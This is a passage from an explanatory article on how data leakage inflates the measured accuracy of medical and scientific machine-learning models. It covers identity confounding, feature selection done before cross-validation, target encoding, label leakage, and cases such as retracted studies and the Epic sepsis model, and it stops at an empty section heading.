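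They then used a dataset of 63 people, 33 with major depression. A simple linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.9996 when they split the two-second segments at random, and 0.939 when they split by person. To check whether recognizing people could produce the higher figure, they trained another classifier to identify the person, without giving it any diagnoses. They then looked up the diagnosis of the person it had identified. These diagnoses separated the patients from the healthy people perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000.

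The result shows that a classifier can get a near-perfect score from identity alone. Reliance on identity is also the obvious explanation for the first classifier's score, although the result doesn't strictly prove it. The inflation was only six points because the subject-wise AUC was already high. The inflated AUC also looked more precise, with a standard deviation over ten repeats of 0.0004, against 0.045 for the subject-wise AUC.

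Inflation can be much larger when the model has learned little about the disease. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire and colleagues (2024) reused a published neural network to distinguish 49 people with Alzheimer's dementia from 49 who complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Its accuracy was 99.8% with a random split of segments. With a subject-wise split, its accuracy was 53.0%, and the 95% interval of 43.1% to 64.8% included the 50% expected from guessing.

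In a second dataset, of 14 people with epilepsy, a network was trained to identify segments containing a seizure. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1% with the subject-wise split. The drop was smaller than in the first dataset, probably because every patient contributed segments with and without seizures, so the network couldn't attach one label to each patient. It could still learn what a seizure looks like in a particular patient, and segments of the same seizure could end up in both the training and test sets.

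Brookshire and colleagues also reviewed 63 studies that had used deep learning to detect neurological or psychiatric conditions from EEG. Only 17 of them (27%) clearly kept each person's data on one side of the train-test split. Another 39 split by segment, three used both methods in different analyses, and four were unclear. The count of 39 may be somewhat high because it includes studies that described dividing recordings into segments but didn't mention how they handled subjects, and studies that deliberately built a separate model for each patient.

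Identity can also inflate accuracy estimates when the predicted quantity changes within a person. Several studies had reported estimating blood pressure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity, with correlations as high as 0.95 between estimated and measured pressure. Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, tried this with 124,427 paired readings from 7,412 people. With subject-wise splits, the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.38. For men's systolic pressure, the average error was 11.8 mmHg, compared with 12.3 mmHg from predicting the median for everyone. They concluded that an ECG alone cannot give a reliable estimate.

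With record-wise splits, the correlations rose to between 0.56 and 0.65. The comparison is not quite fair, because Mousavi and colleagues applied a limit of six readings per person only in the subject-wise runs. One person had supplied 3,689, so some of the rise may come from a few people with very many readings. Still, a dataset of thousands of people evidently doesn't make a record-wise split safe.

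### Measuring identity confounding by shuffling diagnoses

A gap between the two splits suggests identity confounding but doesn't measure it directly. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, proposed a test that does:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving each person one label for all their records.
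2. Split the data record-wise, train a classifier on the shuffled labels, and measure its AUC on the test records.
3. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with the AUC for the real diagnoses.

Shuffling the diagnoses breaks the link between the features and the disease but keeps the link between the features and the person. If the shuffled AUCs are centred well above 0.5, the classifier must be recognising people. If the AUC for the real diagnoses is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, the classifier has also learned something about the disease.

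Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. For voice recordings from 22 people, the shuffled AUCs were centred on 0.95. The AUC for the real diagnoses fell in the middle of the shuffled AUCs, so there was little or no sign that the classifier had learned about Parkinson's. For a finger-tapping task, also with 22 people, the real AUC was in the upper tail of the shuffled AUCs, which suggests that the classifier had learned something about both the disease and the participants' identities. The shuffled AUCs fell as the number of people increased, as in the simulation by Saeb and colleagues.

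### Little's objection to subject-wise splitting

Max Little, who peer-reviewed the paper by Saeb and colleagues, agreed that identity confounding is a problem but disputed its remedy. His objection appeared in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), with comments by a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues.

Little's main argument starts from the assumption in standard cross-validation that all records are independent draws from the same distribution. Suppose that each record comes from picking a person at random and then drawing a measurement from that person's own distribution, which statisticians call a mixture model. The records cluster by person, but each draw is independent of the others, so a random split satisfies the assumption. A subject-wise split violates it because the training set lacks the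 distributions of the people in the test set.

He supported this with voice recordings of people with Parkinson's. For one feature, the distribution in the held-out person always differed significantly from the distribution in everyone else. But successive records from the same person were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average), so he saw no evidence of the dependence that subject-wise splitting is meant to address.

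If one person's records contain part of the pattern that links features to disease, a model trained without those records can't learn that part. The subject-wise error may then be too high, and a gap between the subject-wise and random-split estimates doesn't show which one is wrong. When a study has few people and they differ a lot, the subject-wise estimate also varies widely depending on who is held out. The nearest-neighbour classifier that gets all four walkers wrong is an extreme case.

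Little also pointed out that subject-wise splitting does not remove other confounds. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the ill ones, a classifier that detects age will still do well on a subject-wise test, and readers may believe the result because the researchers followed the recommended procedure. In Brookshire and colleagues' Alzheimer's data, for example, the patients were on average ten years older than the comparison group, although the network evidently made little use of the age difference. Little recommended running both kinds of split, treating an unexpected gap between their results as a warning, and then finding and fixing the confound.

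### The reply, and which uses justify which split

Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnostic tool has to work on people it has no data about. If researchers recruit people at random from the target population, a held-out person is effectively the same as a future patient. They wrote that under a record-wise split, one could diagnose Parkinson's from the length of people's noses. They conceded that even a subject-wise estimate can be too optimistic if developers keep adjusting a model after seeing its results on the same held-out people.

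Varoquaux's comments help to explain why the two sides disagree. Expected error can mean the average error on new people or the error on further records from people already in the training data. A record-wise split estimates the second if the records behave as in Little's mixture model. A clinic that diagnoses new patients needs the first, and each new patient's records come from a distribution that wasn't in the mixture. So Little's statistical argument holds for tools used on people already in the training data, but diagnostic tools are rarely used that way.

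In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, an earlier version of their work on the shuffling test, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) used Little's own model to simulate data for 20 people, with no effect of disease. The record-wise AUC was 0.89, although no classifier could have averaged above 0.5 on new people.

The argument about small samples is partly right. In the phone data, the 27% error with two people comes from a model trained on one person, and a model trained on 29 people does much better. Chaibub Neto and colleagues also found that, under subject-wise splits, classifiers in the mPower data learned less than they could have. But small samples can't explain the AUC of 0.95 with shuffled diagnoses, because there was no disease pattern to miss. Recruiting more people reduces the small-sample problem, which a record-wise split would hide.

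Little's point about other confounds is valid, and those confounds are hard to correct for. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a test for whether a model's predictions depend on a given confound. Applied to brain scans from 1,865 people, the test showed that standard corrections sometimes fail. A correction may even leak information about the confounds into the features. *Confound-leakage* describes a model that identified attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech with an AUC of 0.71. After researchers tried to remove the effects of age, sex, education and depression from the features, the AUC rose to 0.86, possibly because of such leakage.

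The choice of split therefore depends on what will be new when people use the model:

| Intended use | What will be new | What to hold out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing new patients | The person | All records of some people |
| Predicting the course of a known patient's illness | The date | Each patient's later records |
| Diagnosing patients at other hospitals | The person and the hospital | All records from some hospitals |
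| Reading commands from a user who has calibrated the device | The session | The user's later sessions |

The last row describes a brain–computer interface, which turns brain signals into commands. Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) compared more than 100,000 trained EEG models in *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning* and concluded that developers should not train and test on the same person except in cases like this one. Even then, a random split of records is usually wrong, because it ignores their order in time.

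### Time, hospitals and protein families

A random split of records from different dates lets a model train on later records than the ones it is tested on. For example, if a patient's later records show that they have fallen ill and those records are in the training set, the model can use them to "predict" the illness when tested on an earlier record. A doctor at that time could not have done this, because the later records did not exist yet.

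Slow change has a similar effect even without any such event. Suppose a patient's blood pressure, scaled to have a variance of 1, has a correlation of ρ from one week to the next, ρ² over two weeks, and so on. The best linear estimate of a missing week from the weeks on either side has an expected squared error of

(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²),

while the best forecast h weeks ahead has an expected squared error of

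1 − ρ^(2h).

With ρ = 0.9, these squared errors are about 0.10 for the missing week and 0.88 for a forecast ten weeks ahead. A developer who tests on randomly chosen weeks, with the neighbouring weeks in the training set, could report a squared error about an eighth of what the model will have in use. Testing only on later records avoids this and also shows how well the model performs after changes such as new equipment or treatments. How much the order matters depends on the dataset, and a later section gives the average effect across many datasets.

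Records from the same hospital can be related, just as records from the same person can. Suppose a specialist centre supplies most of the ill patients in a dataset and a general clinic supplies most of the healthy ones. A model that recognises the centre's scanner will then do well even on a subject-wise split, because the new people in the test set come from the same two places. The signs of a hospital can be subtle, as with the staining and scanning of the tissue slides described earlier. Brookshire and colleagues recall a data-mining competition in which the patient ID number helped to predict breast cancer, perhaps because the organisers had merged records from several institutions. Varoquaux and his collaborators held out whole sites to test whether a diagnosis of autism from brain scans would carry over to other sites.

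Proteins in the same family evolved from a common ancestor and tend to have similar sequences and often similar functions, so a random split tests a model largely on relatives of its training proteins. Developers can instead group sequences by similarity and put each group entirely in the training set or the test set, as in the peptide comparison in the previous section. This split suits a biologist who wants predictions for unfamiliar proteins, but it makes the test harder than the actual task for one who studies new members of a well-known family.

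### Maps, and when blocking is too pessimistic

Ecologists have argued about the same problem when making maps. They might measure the mass of vegetation at a few hundred sites, train a model to predict it from climate and satellite data, and use the model to fill in the rest of the map. Nearby places are usually similar, so a test site with a training site next to it is easy to predict. In spatial cross-validation, researchers hold out whole blocks of the area or exclude all training sites within some distance of the test site.

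The choice of evaluation method can greatly change the results. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study of forest biomass in central Africa in which the share of variance explained ranged from 0.14 to 0.53, depending on the method. For a global map of nematodes (roundworms), the share was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation.

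The lower figure can be too low, as Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) showed in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon basin as the truth, so they could calculate any model's real error across the whole area. They then drew 500 sites, trained a model on them, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three sampling plans.

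Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the sites were spread across the area, but too optimistic when they were clustered. The spatial methods were too pessimistic under all three plans, and the worst was the one that excluded every training site within 350 km. With well-spread sites, most places on the map have a training site fairly close, so a test that removes all the close ones measures the error in unusually remote places.

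Wadoux and colleagues instead recommend a probability sample, in which new test sites are chosen at random from the whole map and each place has a known chance of selection. This gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy however similar neighbouring places are, for the same reason that a random sample of patients does. But it requires new fieldwork, and many maps rely on existing measurements.

Linnenbrink and colleagues repeated the experiment with additional sampling plans and tested a compromise. They chose the folds so that test sites were about as far from the nearest training site as the places on the map are. The resulting folds resemble random ones when the sites are well spread and spatial blocks when they are clustered. The estimates were close to the real error except when the model had to predict a region with no training sites. In that case, every form of cross-validation was too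 optimistic, including spatial blocks. Such a region can have conditions that don't occur in the training data, and no way of splitting the data can test a model on those. They therefore suggest limiting both the map and its stated accuracy to places whose conditions resemble those in the training data.

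## How can preparing the data give the test answers away?

Before training a classifier, developers usually fill in missing values, put the features on a common scale, turn categories into numbers and drop features that look useless. Most of these steps involve a calculation on the data, such as an average or a correlation. If a developer runs the calculation on the whole dataset before splitting it, the test cases influence the features that the model trains on. This can happen even when no record, person or hospital appears on both sides of the split.

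The damage depends mainly on whether the calculation uses the labels, since using them can put the test answers into the features. If it uses only the features, the damage is usually small.

### Choosing features before cross-validating

Datasets in genetics and brain imaging often have thousands of features but only a few dozen people, so researchers begin by picking the features most closely related to the labels. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, uses a simulation to show what can go wrong. The simulated dataset has 50 people in two equal classes and 5,000 features, all random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any classifier's expected accuracy on new people is 50%. A researcher keeps the 100 features that correlate best with the labels across all 50 people, then cross-validates a classifier that uses only those features.

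With 50 people, the correlation between a random feature and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 features are the 2% with the strongest correlations, all above about 0.33 in absolute value. These correlations would vanish in new people, but they hold among these 50, including in the test folds, because the labels of the test cases helped to pick the features.

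Each correlation is weak, but 100 of them add up. If a kept feature has variance 1 and correlation r with the labels, the expected squared difference between two people on that feature is

same class: 2(1 − r²)

opposite classes: 2(1 − r²) + 4r².

With r at 0.37, a typical value for the kept features, these are 1.73 and 2.27. People in opposite classes are therefore about 30% further apart in squared distance than people in the same class, while chance variation in that distance, summed over 100 features, is about 14%. As a result, a test person's nearest neighbour in the training folds almost always has the same label. Cross-validating a nearest-neighbour classifier on these features gives an error rate of a few per cent, although the true rate is 50%.

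The correct procedure repeats the selection in every round of cross-validation. The researcher first sets aside one fold, then calculates the correlations from the remaining people only, keeps the best 100 features, fits the classifier using them, and tests it on that fold.

The selected features still separate the people in the training set by label, but in the test fold their correlations with the labels average zero, so the estimated accuracy is near 50%. The selected features differ from round to round, which is not a problem because cross-validation estimates the accuracy of a procedure rather than of one particular model.

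Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the mistake in published work on classifying tumours by gene activity. Several teams had reported accuracies of 90% or more using two or three genes. One of these teams had chosen its genes using all the samples, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits into training and test sets. Averaging could not remove the bias, because the team had already used the samples in every test set to choose the genes.

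Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. When they added genes one at a time and cross-validated only the classifier, the error was lowest with three genes, at 6.5%. When they repeated the selection in every round of cross-validation, the error was about 15% with more than seven genes. In another experiment, with a different classifier and search, they kept a random half of the samples out of the selection, and did this 50 times. The lowest average error on the held-out half was 17.5%. The bias was smaller for 72 leukaemia samples, because the two types of leukaemia in the data are easier to tell apart.

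They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene carried any information about them. Selecting genes on all the shuffled samples and then cross-validating gave an average error close to zero with 128 genes. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, which is roughly the error rate of guessing. Guessing gives an error below 50% here because 65% of the samples are tumours, and someone who called a random 65% of them tumours would be wrong about 46% of the time.

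### The suicidal-ideation study

In 2017 Marcel Just and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that a classifier could tell from brain scans which young adults had thought about suicide. They scanned 79 people thinking about words such as "death" and "carefree", and excluded those whose scans they judged too noisy. The main analysis used 17 people who had thought about suicide and 17 who had not. In leave-one-out cross-validation the classifier was right about 15 of the first group and 16 of the second, or 91% overall.

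The final model used six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021), in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, concluded that a stepwise search had picked these words and regions by how well they separated the two groups, using all 34 people. There are nearly 600,000 ways to choose six words from 30. A stepwise search tries only a small part of them, but it keeps whatever improves the score at each step, and with 34 people, one more correct answer raises accuracy by about three percentage points. In an earlier step, the original team had measured how stable each region's responses were without using the person it was about to test, but choosing the words and regions with everyone's data undid that precaution.

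Verstynen and Körding used the team's published data and code to remove the selections one at a time:

| Words | Regions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | The original five | 91% |
| The original six | All | 65% |
| All | The original five | 59% |
| All | All | 41% |
| One, from a fresh search | Two, from a fresh search | 32% |

The drop from 91% to 41% may not be due to inflation alone. Good feature selection can improve a model by removing noise, so a model with every word and region might do worse than one with properly selected features. The 32% also needs care, because the fresh search used all 34 people too. That search is mainly useful for showing how unstable the selection was, because it kept only one word, "vitality", and two regions, only one of which was among the original five. Accuracies below 50% are less strange than they look, because with 34 people, 41% has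 a 95% margin of about 17 points either way, and leave-one-out testing can push scores below chance, as a later section explains.

The reanalysis also involved some guesswork, because the original team had not released all its code. But the April 2023 retraction notice confirmed that the method had overestimated accuracy because the team had tuned the features to that particular dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*.

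The journal's reviewers had raised doubts before publication, according to peer-review records described in Retraction Watch's *How a now-retracted study got published in the first place*. One reviewer asked for a test on a separate group of people. After a revision, another objected that the main analysis still rested on 34 participants "cherry-picked" from 79. The revised paper reported 87% accuracy in a further test on 21 of the excluded participants. A test on new people would have been much better evidence than the main result, but a reviewer noticed "several irregularities in the details" and wanted an independent replication without the "fudge factors".

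The chief editor rejected the paper in July 2017 and offered to consider a version with a new sample. In October the journal published the paper without a new sample, and the paper presented the 21 excluded participants as a replication. The reason for the reversal is not in the records. Just and a co-author later included these findings in their application for a larger study, which won a five-year, $3.8 million grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health.

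In a published critique, Dukart et al. (2021) called for strict nested cross-validation and replication in held-out data. Verstynen and Körding had submitted their own critique to the journal in the summer of 2020, more than two and a half years before the retraction. By the time the study was retracted, other papers had cited it 134 times. Just told Retraction Watch that the error had "overestimated the strength of the main finding", but that "the main effect is present and clearly reliable". He said the group was preparing a paper with corrected results. The reanalysis found no evidence of even a modest effect. It can't rule one out, since a true accuracy of 55% would fit within the margin around 41%, but 55% is far below the 91% claimed.

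### Averages that contain the answer

Some features, such as postcodes, have too many categories for a model to treat separately. Target encoding replaces each category with the average label of its members. If a lender labels defaults 1 and repayments 0, a postcode where two of five borrowers defaulted becomes 0.4. This leaks information about each borrower's label, because the average includes it.

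Suppose a category has c cases, including case i. If the developer averages over the full dataset, the encoding for case i is

encoding = (1/c) × label of case i + ((c − 1)/c) × average label of the other cases.

The case's own label therefore has a weight of 1/c, and changing it from 0 to 1 raises the encoding by 1/c. Developers often steady the averages of small categories by adding m imaginary cases whose label is the overall average. This reduces the weight to about 1/(c + m) but doesn't eliminate it.

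Even a meaningless category can look predictive as a result. Suppose postcodes are assigned at random and the labels are coin tosses. With five people in each postcode, the expected encoding is 0.6 for someone who defaulted and 0.4 for someone who repaid. Ranking people by the encoding alone gives an AUC of 0.75, when the true value is 0.5. With two people per postcode the AUC is about 0.88, and with 50 it is 0.58. When Sharma added such a category to datasets with other features, the inflation also shrank as the categories grew. It was smaller than in this calculation, as one would expect when a model has other features to use.

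The remedy is to calculate the averages from the training set alone and give each test case the average for its category. In Sharma's clean version, the average for each training case also left out that case's own label. Otherwise the model would learn to rely on a feature that contains the answer during training but not during the test, and it would do worse on new cases.

### Steps that ignore the labels

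Standardising a feature means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a developer calculates both from the full dataset of n cases, each test case has a weight of only 1/n in the average, and its label isn't used. This helps to explain the tiny effect in Sharma's experiments. Filling in missing values with the median of the full dataset is similar, and its average effect in those experiments was also close to zero.

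Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman insist on leaving samples out before any feature selection that uses the labels, but they allow screening without labels on the full dataset. For example, they allow keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance across all 50 samples before starting cross-validation. However, Moscovich and Rosset (2019) found in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* that filtering by variance, rescaling and grouping rare categories can all bias the estimate, and that the bias can go in either direction.

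A simplified example of grouping shows how both directions are possible. Suppose a lender wants to predict the size of each borrower's loss from their postcode. Average losses have variance τ² between postcodes, and individual losses have variance σ² within a postcode. To avoid small groups, the developer merges every postcode that has only one case into a group called "other".

Now take a postcode with two cases, one in the training set and one in the test set. If the developer groups the full dataset before splitting, this postcode has two cases and stays separate. The model predicts the test case's loss from a single training case, with an expected squared error of

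2σ².

If the developer groups only the training set, the postcode has one case there and goes into "other". The model predicts something close to the overall average, with an expected squared error of about

σ² + τ².

The second figure applies to a new borrower, whose loss can't affect how the developer grouped the data. Grouping too early therefore changes the measured error by σ² − τ² for such cases. The model looks better than it is if postcodes differ a lot, and worse if they differ little, even though the developer never looked at a label while grouping.

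### Cancer diagnosis from microbial DNA

It can be hard to tell whether a preparation step has used the labels. In 2020 Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA and RNA could identify a patient's cancer. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, the archive that also supplied the tissue slides discussed earlier. Sequencing machines break genetic material into short fragments called reads. The team removed the reads that earlier processing had matched to the human genome, compared the rest with a database of microbes, and trained classifiers on the number of reads from each genus. Most of the classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate.

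Some of the microbes they relied on had no known connection with people. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalysed the data and found two errors. One inflated the bacterial counts. Many human reads had survived the filtering, and the microbe database included draft bacterial genomes containing stretches of human DNA, so the software counted human reads as bacteria. Bladder samples appeared to have an average of 560,000 reads from *Streptococcus*, but Gihawi and colleagues found only 36.

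The other error, in the normalisation of the counts, could make a classifier look accurate, which wrong counts alone don't necessarily do. The team had adjusted the raw counts to remove differences between batches, such as those between sequencing centres, and trained its classifiers on the adjusted values. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects shrimp. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples from one cancer of the adrenal gland had the value 3.078874655 for this virus, and only 77 other samples in the whole collection had a value that low. Flagging every sample at or below this value would catch 90% of these cancers, and 48% of the flagged samples would be from this cancer, although it makes up less than half a per cent of all samples.

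Gihawi and colleagues then looked for a larger set of uninformative features. They found 66 genera whose raw counts were all zero across 12,803 tumours, so no classifier could use those counts to tell the tumours apart. They replaced the zeros with the normalised values for the same tumours and genera, and ran the original team's code for each of 32 cancer types. The median sensitivity was 94% and the median specificity 90%. For 14 of the cancer types, the AUC was at least as high as in the original study.

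The original team disputed this diagnosis. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) replied that the normalisation was never given the cancer types. Within each sequencing centre, they trained separate classifiers on raw and on normalised counts, and found that both kinds performed about equally well and relied on similar microbes. Performance fell when they scrambled the labels. They also repeated their analyses after removing human reads more thoroughly, and still found differences between cancer types.

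These results are evidence of some signal in the raw counts, but that signal can't explain the accurate classifiers that Gihawi and colleagues built from zeros. Scrambling the labels doesn't settle the matter either, because if normalisation has already marked the samples by cancer type, scrambling afterwards lowers performance whether the classifier relies on those artificial marks or on real microbes. Ambroise and McLachlan's shuffling was more revealing because they did it before selecting the genes, so the faulty selection step could still pick genes that happened to match the meaningless labels.

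Normalisation could mark samples by cancer type without access to the types, through anything that varies with them. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer*, a review of the field, warns that differences between sequencing centres can coincide with clinical differences, and that such artefacts can dominate when samples contain very little microbial material. This may explain the error, but Gihawi and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know exactly where the normalisation had gone wrong.

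*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the retraction notice in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert review had confirmed problems with some of the findings, and the data no longer supported the corresponding conclusions. Knight accepted that the retraction was warranted but still held that the paper's major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

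By then the paper had more than 600 citations and had helped launch a company, Micronoma. More than a dozen other studies had used its data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of these studies, on predicting survival and drug response, after they reanalysed their data with updated methods and could not reproduce their results (*Retraction Note*).

A later recount, *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, covered 5,734 samples from 25 cancer types and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Steven Salzberg worked on both the recount and the 2023 critique. He said in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study, scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* that the team had found no association between microbes and many types of cancer.

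## What if the model is given information that arrives too late?

Some features reveal the label because they record the outcome or follow from it, a problem researchers call label leakage. The labels have usually entered the features through a hospital's ordinary work before the developer sees the data, whereas in target encoding the developer puts them there by averaging them. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for the blood-pressure drugs mentioned earlier only recovers a diagnosis that a doctor has already made.

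In 2018 Ye and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.870 for predicting who would develop high blood pressure within a year. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) points out that five of the six most important features were common blood-pressure drugs, such as lisinopril and losartan. Some of the people who seemed to develop the condition may already have been taking medicine for it without a diagnosis on file.

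They showed the effect on other data, using a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One of its features was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after a patient has entered intensive care. Removing that feature lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the positive predictive value from 49% to 17%.

### Why a clean split cannot reveal it

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which arriving patients will die there. Its archive holds records of 1,000 past patients, of whom 100 died. Staff entered a code for palliative care (care that aims at comfort instead of cure) for 80 of those who died and 9 of those who survived. A classifier that predicts death only when the code is present classifies 80 + 891 = 971 patients correctly, an accuracy of 97.1%. But new patients don't have the code when they arrive, so in use the classifier predicts that everyone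 will survive. Its accuracy falls to 90% and its sensitivity is zero.

A random split can't reveal this, because the code is about equally informative in the training set and the test set. Splitting by patient, hospital or year doesn't help either if staff record the code the same way everywhere. Ye and colleagues had tested their model on records from the following year, where the drugs were just as informative.

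Comparing different kinds of model doesn't reveal label leakage either, since they can all use the same leaked feature. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained ten kinds of model on a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had had a heart attack. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, as many earlier studies of this survey had reported. Without two features, a past diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, the AUC of all ten fell to about 0.84. Some of the lost information may have been legitimate, because angina can also come before a heart attack and the survey doesn't show which came first.

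Sometimes a feature is part of the outcome's definition. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from laboratory values, and the review *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found many studies that used those same values to predict whether a patient had the disease. A model built this way may help sort records automatically, but its accuracy is not evidence that it can predict the disease early.

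Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can identify label leakage, and that researchers have to work out how each feature relates to the outcome over time. A surprisingly important feature is a useful warning, as the blood-pressure drugs were, but a legitimate feature can be just as important.

### Predicting death from billing codes

When a patient leaves a US hospital, trained staff read the notes and assign diagnostic codes, mainly for billing. In December 2025, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues tested how well these codes alone could "predict" whether a patient would die during the same stay (*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*). They used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, with 180,640 patients and 422,534 admissions. They split the data by admission date and kept all of each patient's admissions on the same side, which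 is stricter than splitting admissions at random.

Three kinds of model had AUCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used many other features from the same records. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The figure for brain death is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 13 to 948. None of these codes was available while the patient was in the hospital.

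Deleting the obvious codes might not be enough. One of the models also relied on a code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code may be a sign that the patient will survive.

The experiment doesn't show how large the inflation is. Staff would have known some of the diagnoses, such as diabetes, when the patient arrived, so a model could legitimately have used them. But MIMIC-IV doesn't record when each code was entered, so no one can rerun the models with only the codes known by then.

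Ramadan and colleagues also reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, chosen for their high number of citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome of the current admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnostic codes from that same admission. According to the documentation for both databases, these codes are assigned after discharge. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun the 37 models, and some may have depended little on the codes.

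### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018 Epic, a US company that makes software for patient records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score above which clinicians receive an alert. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, a standard treatment for sepsis.

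Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). At an alert threshold of 6, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

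The 2021 validation counted only scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but clinicians often suspect sepsis and start treating it earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took the highest score in each hospitalization before each of three cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they treated as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

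| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis are the same in all three rows. In the last row, alerts were correct about as often as if patients had been picked at random. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria, so many scores in the middle row were made after clinicians had begun to act.

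### How the cut-off time drives the figure

A later cut-off lets the model use more information, including the clinicians' response. Suppose a patient arrives at 8:00 with a score of 3. At 10:00 a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, and the score rises to 9. At 11:00 the patient meets the criteria for sepsis. If the alert threshold is 6, the model counts as predicting this case an hour early with a cut-off of 11:00, but as missing it with a cut-off of 10:00.

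The cut-off also changes how many scores each patient has, which matters because only the highest one counts. Imagine that the scores are independent random numbers with no relation to sepsis. If a patient with sepsis has n₁ scores and another patient has n₀, each of the n₁ + n₀ scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that the patient with sepsis ranks higher is

AUC = n₁ / (n₁ + n₀).

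In Kamran and colleagues' data, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the rest. If we compare two patients with these stays and count every score up to discharge, random scores give an AUC of 268/354, or about 0.76. But patients with sepsis met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. If we count only the first 5 hours of scores for the patient with sepsis, and still count the other patient's scores up to discharge, random scores give 5/91, or about 0.05. Real scores change slowly from one hour to the next, so the effect is much weaker, but in the same direction. Counting the whole stay makes the model look better than it is, and an early cut-off can push the AUC below 0.5.

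Unequal cut-offs can also cause leakage in training. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common design in which developers cut off the records of patients who develop the illness when it begins, but keep the full stay for everyone else. Events that typically happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients who never had the illness. A model can learn to treat these events as signs of low risk, although they haven't happened yet when it makes its prediction.

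### Objections to the low figures

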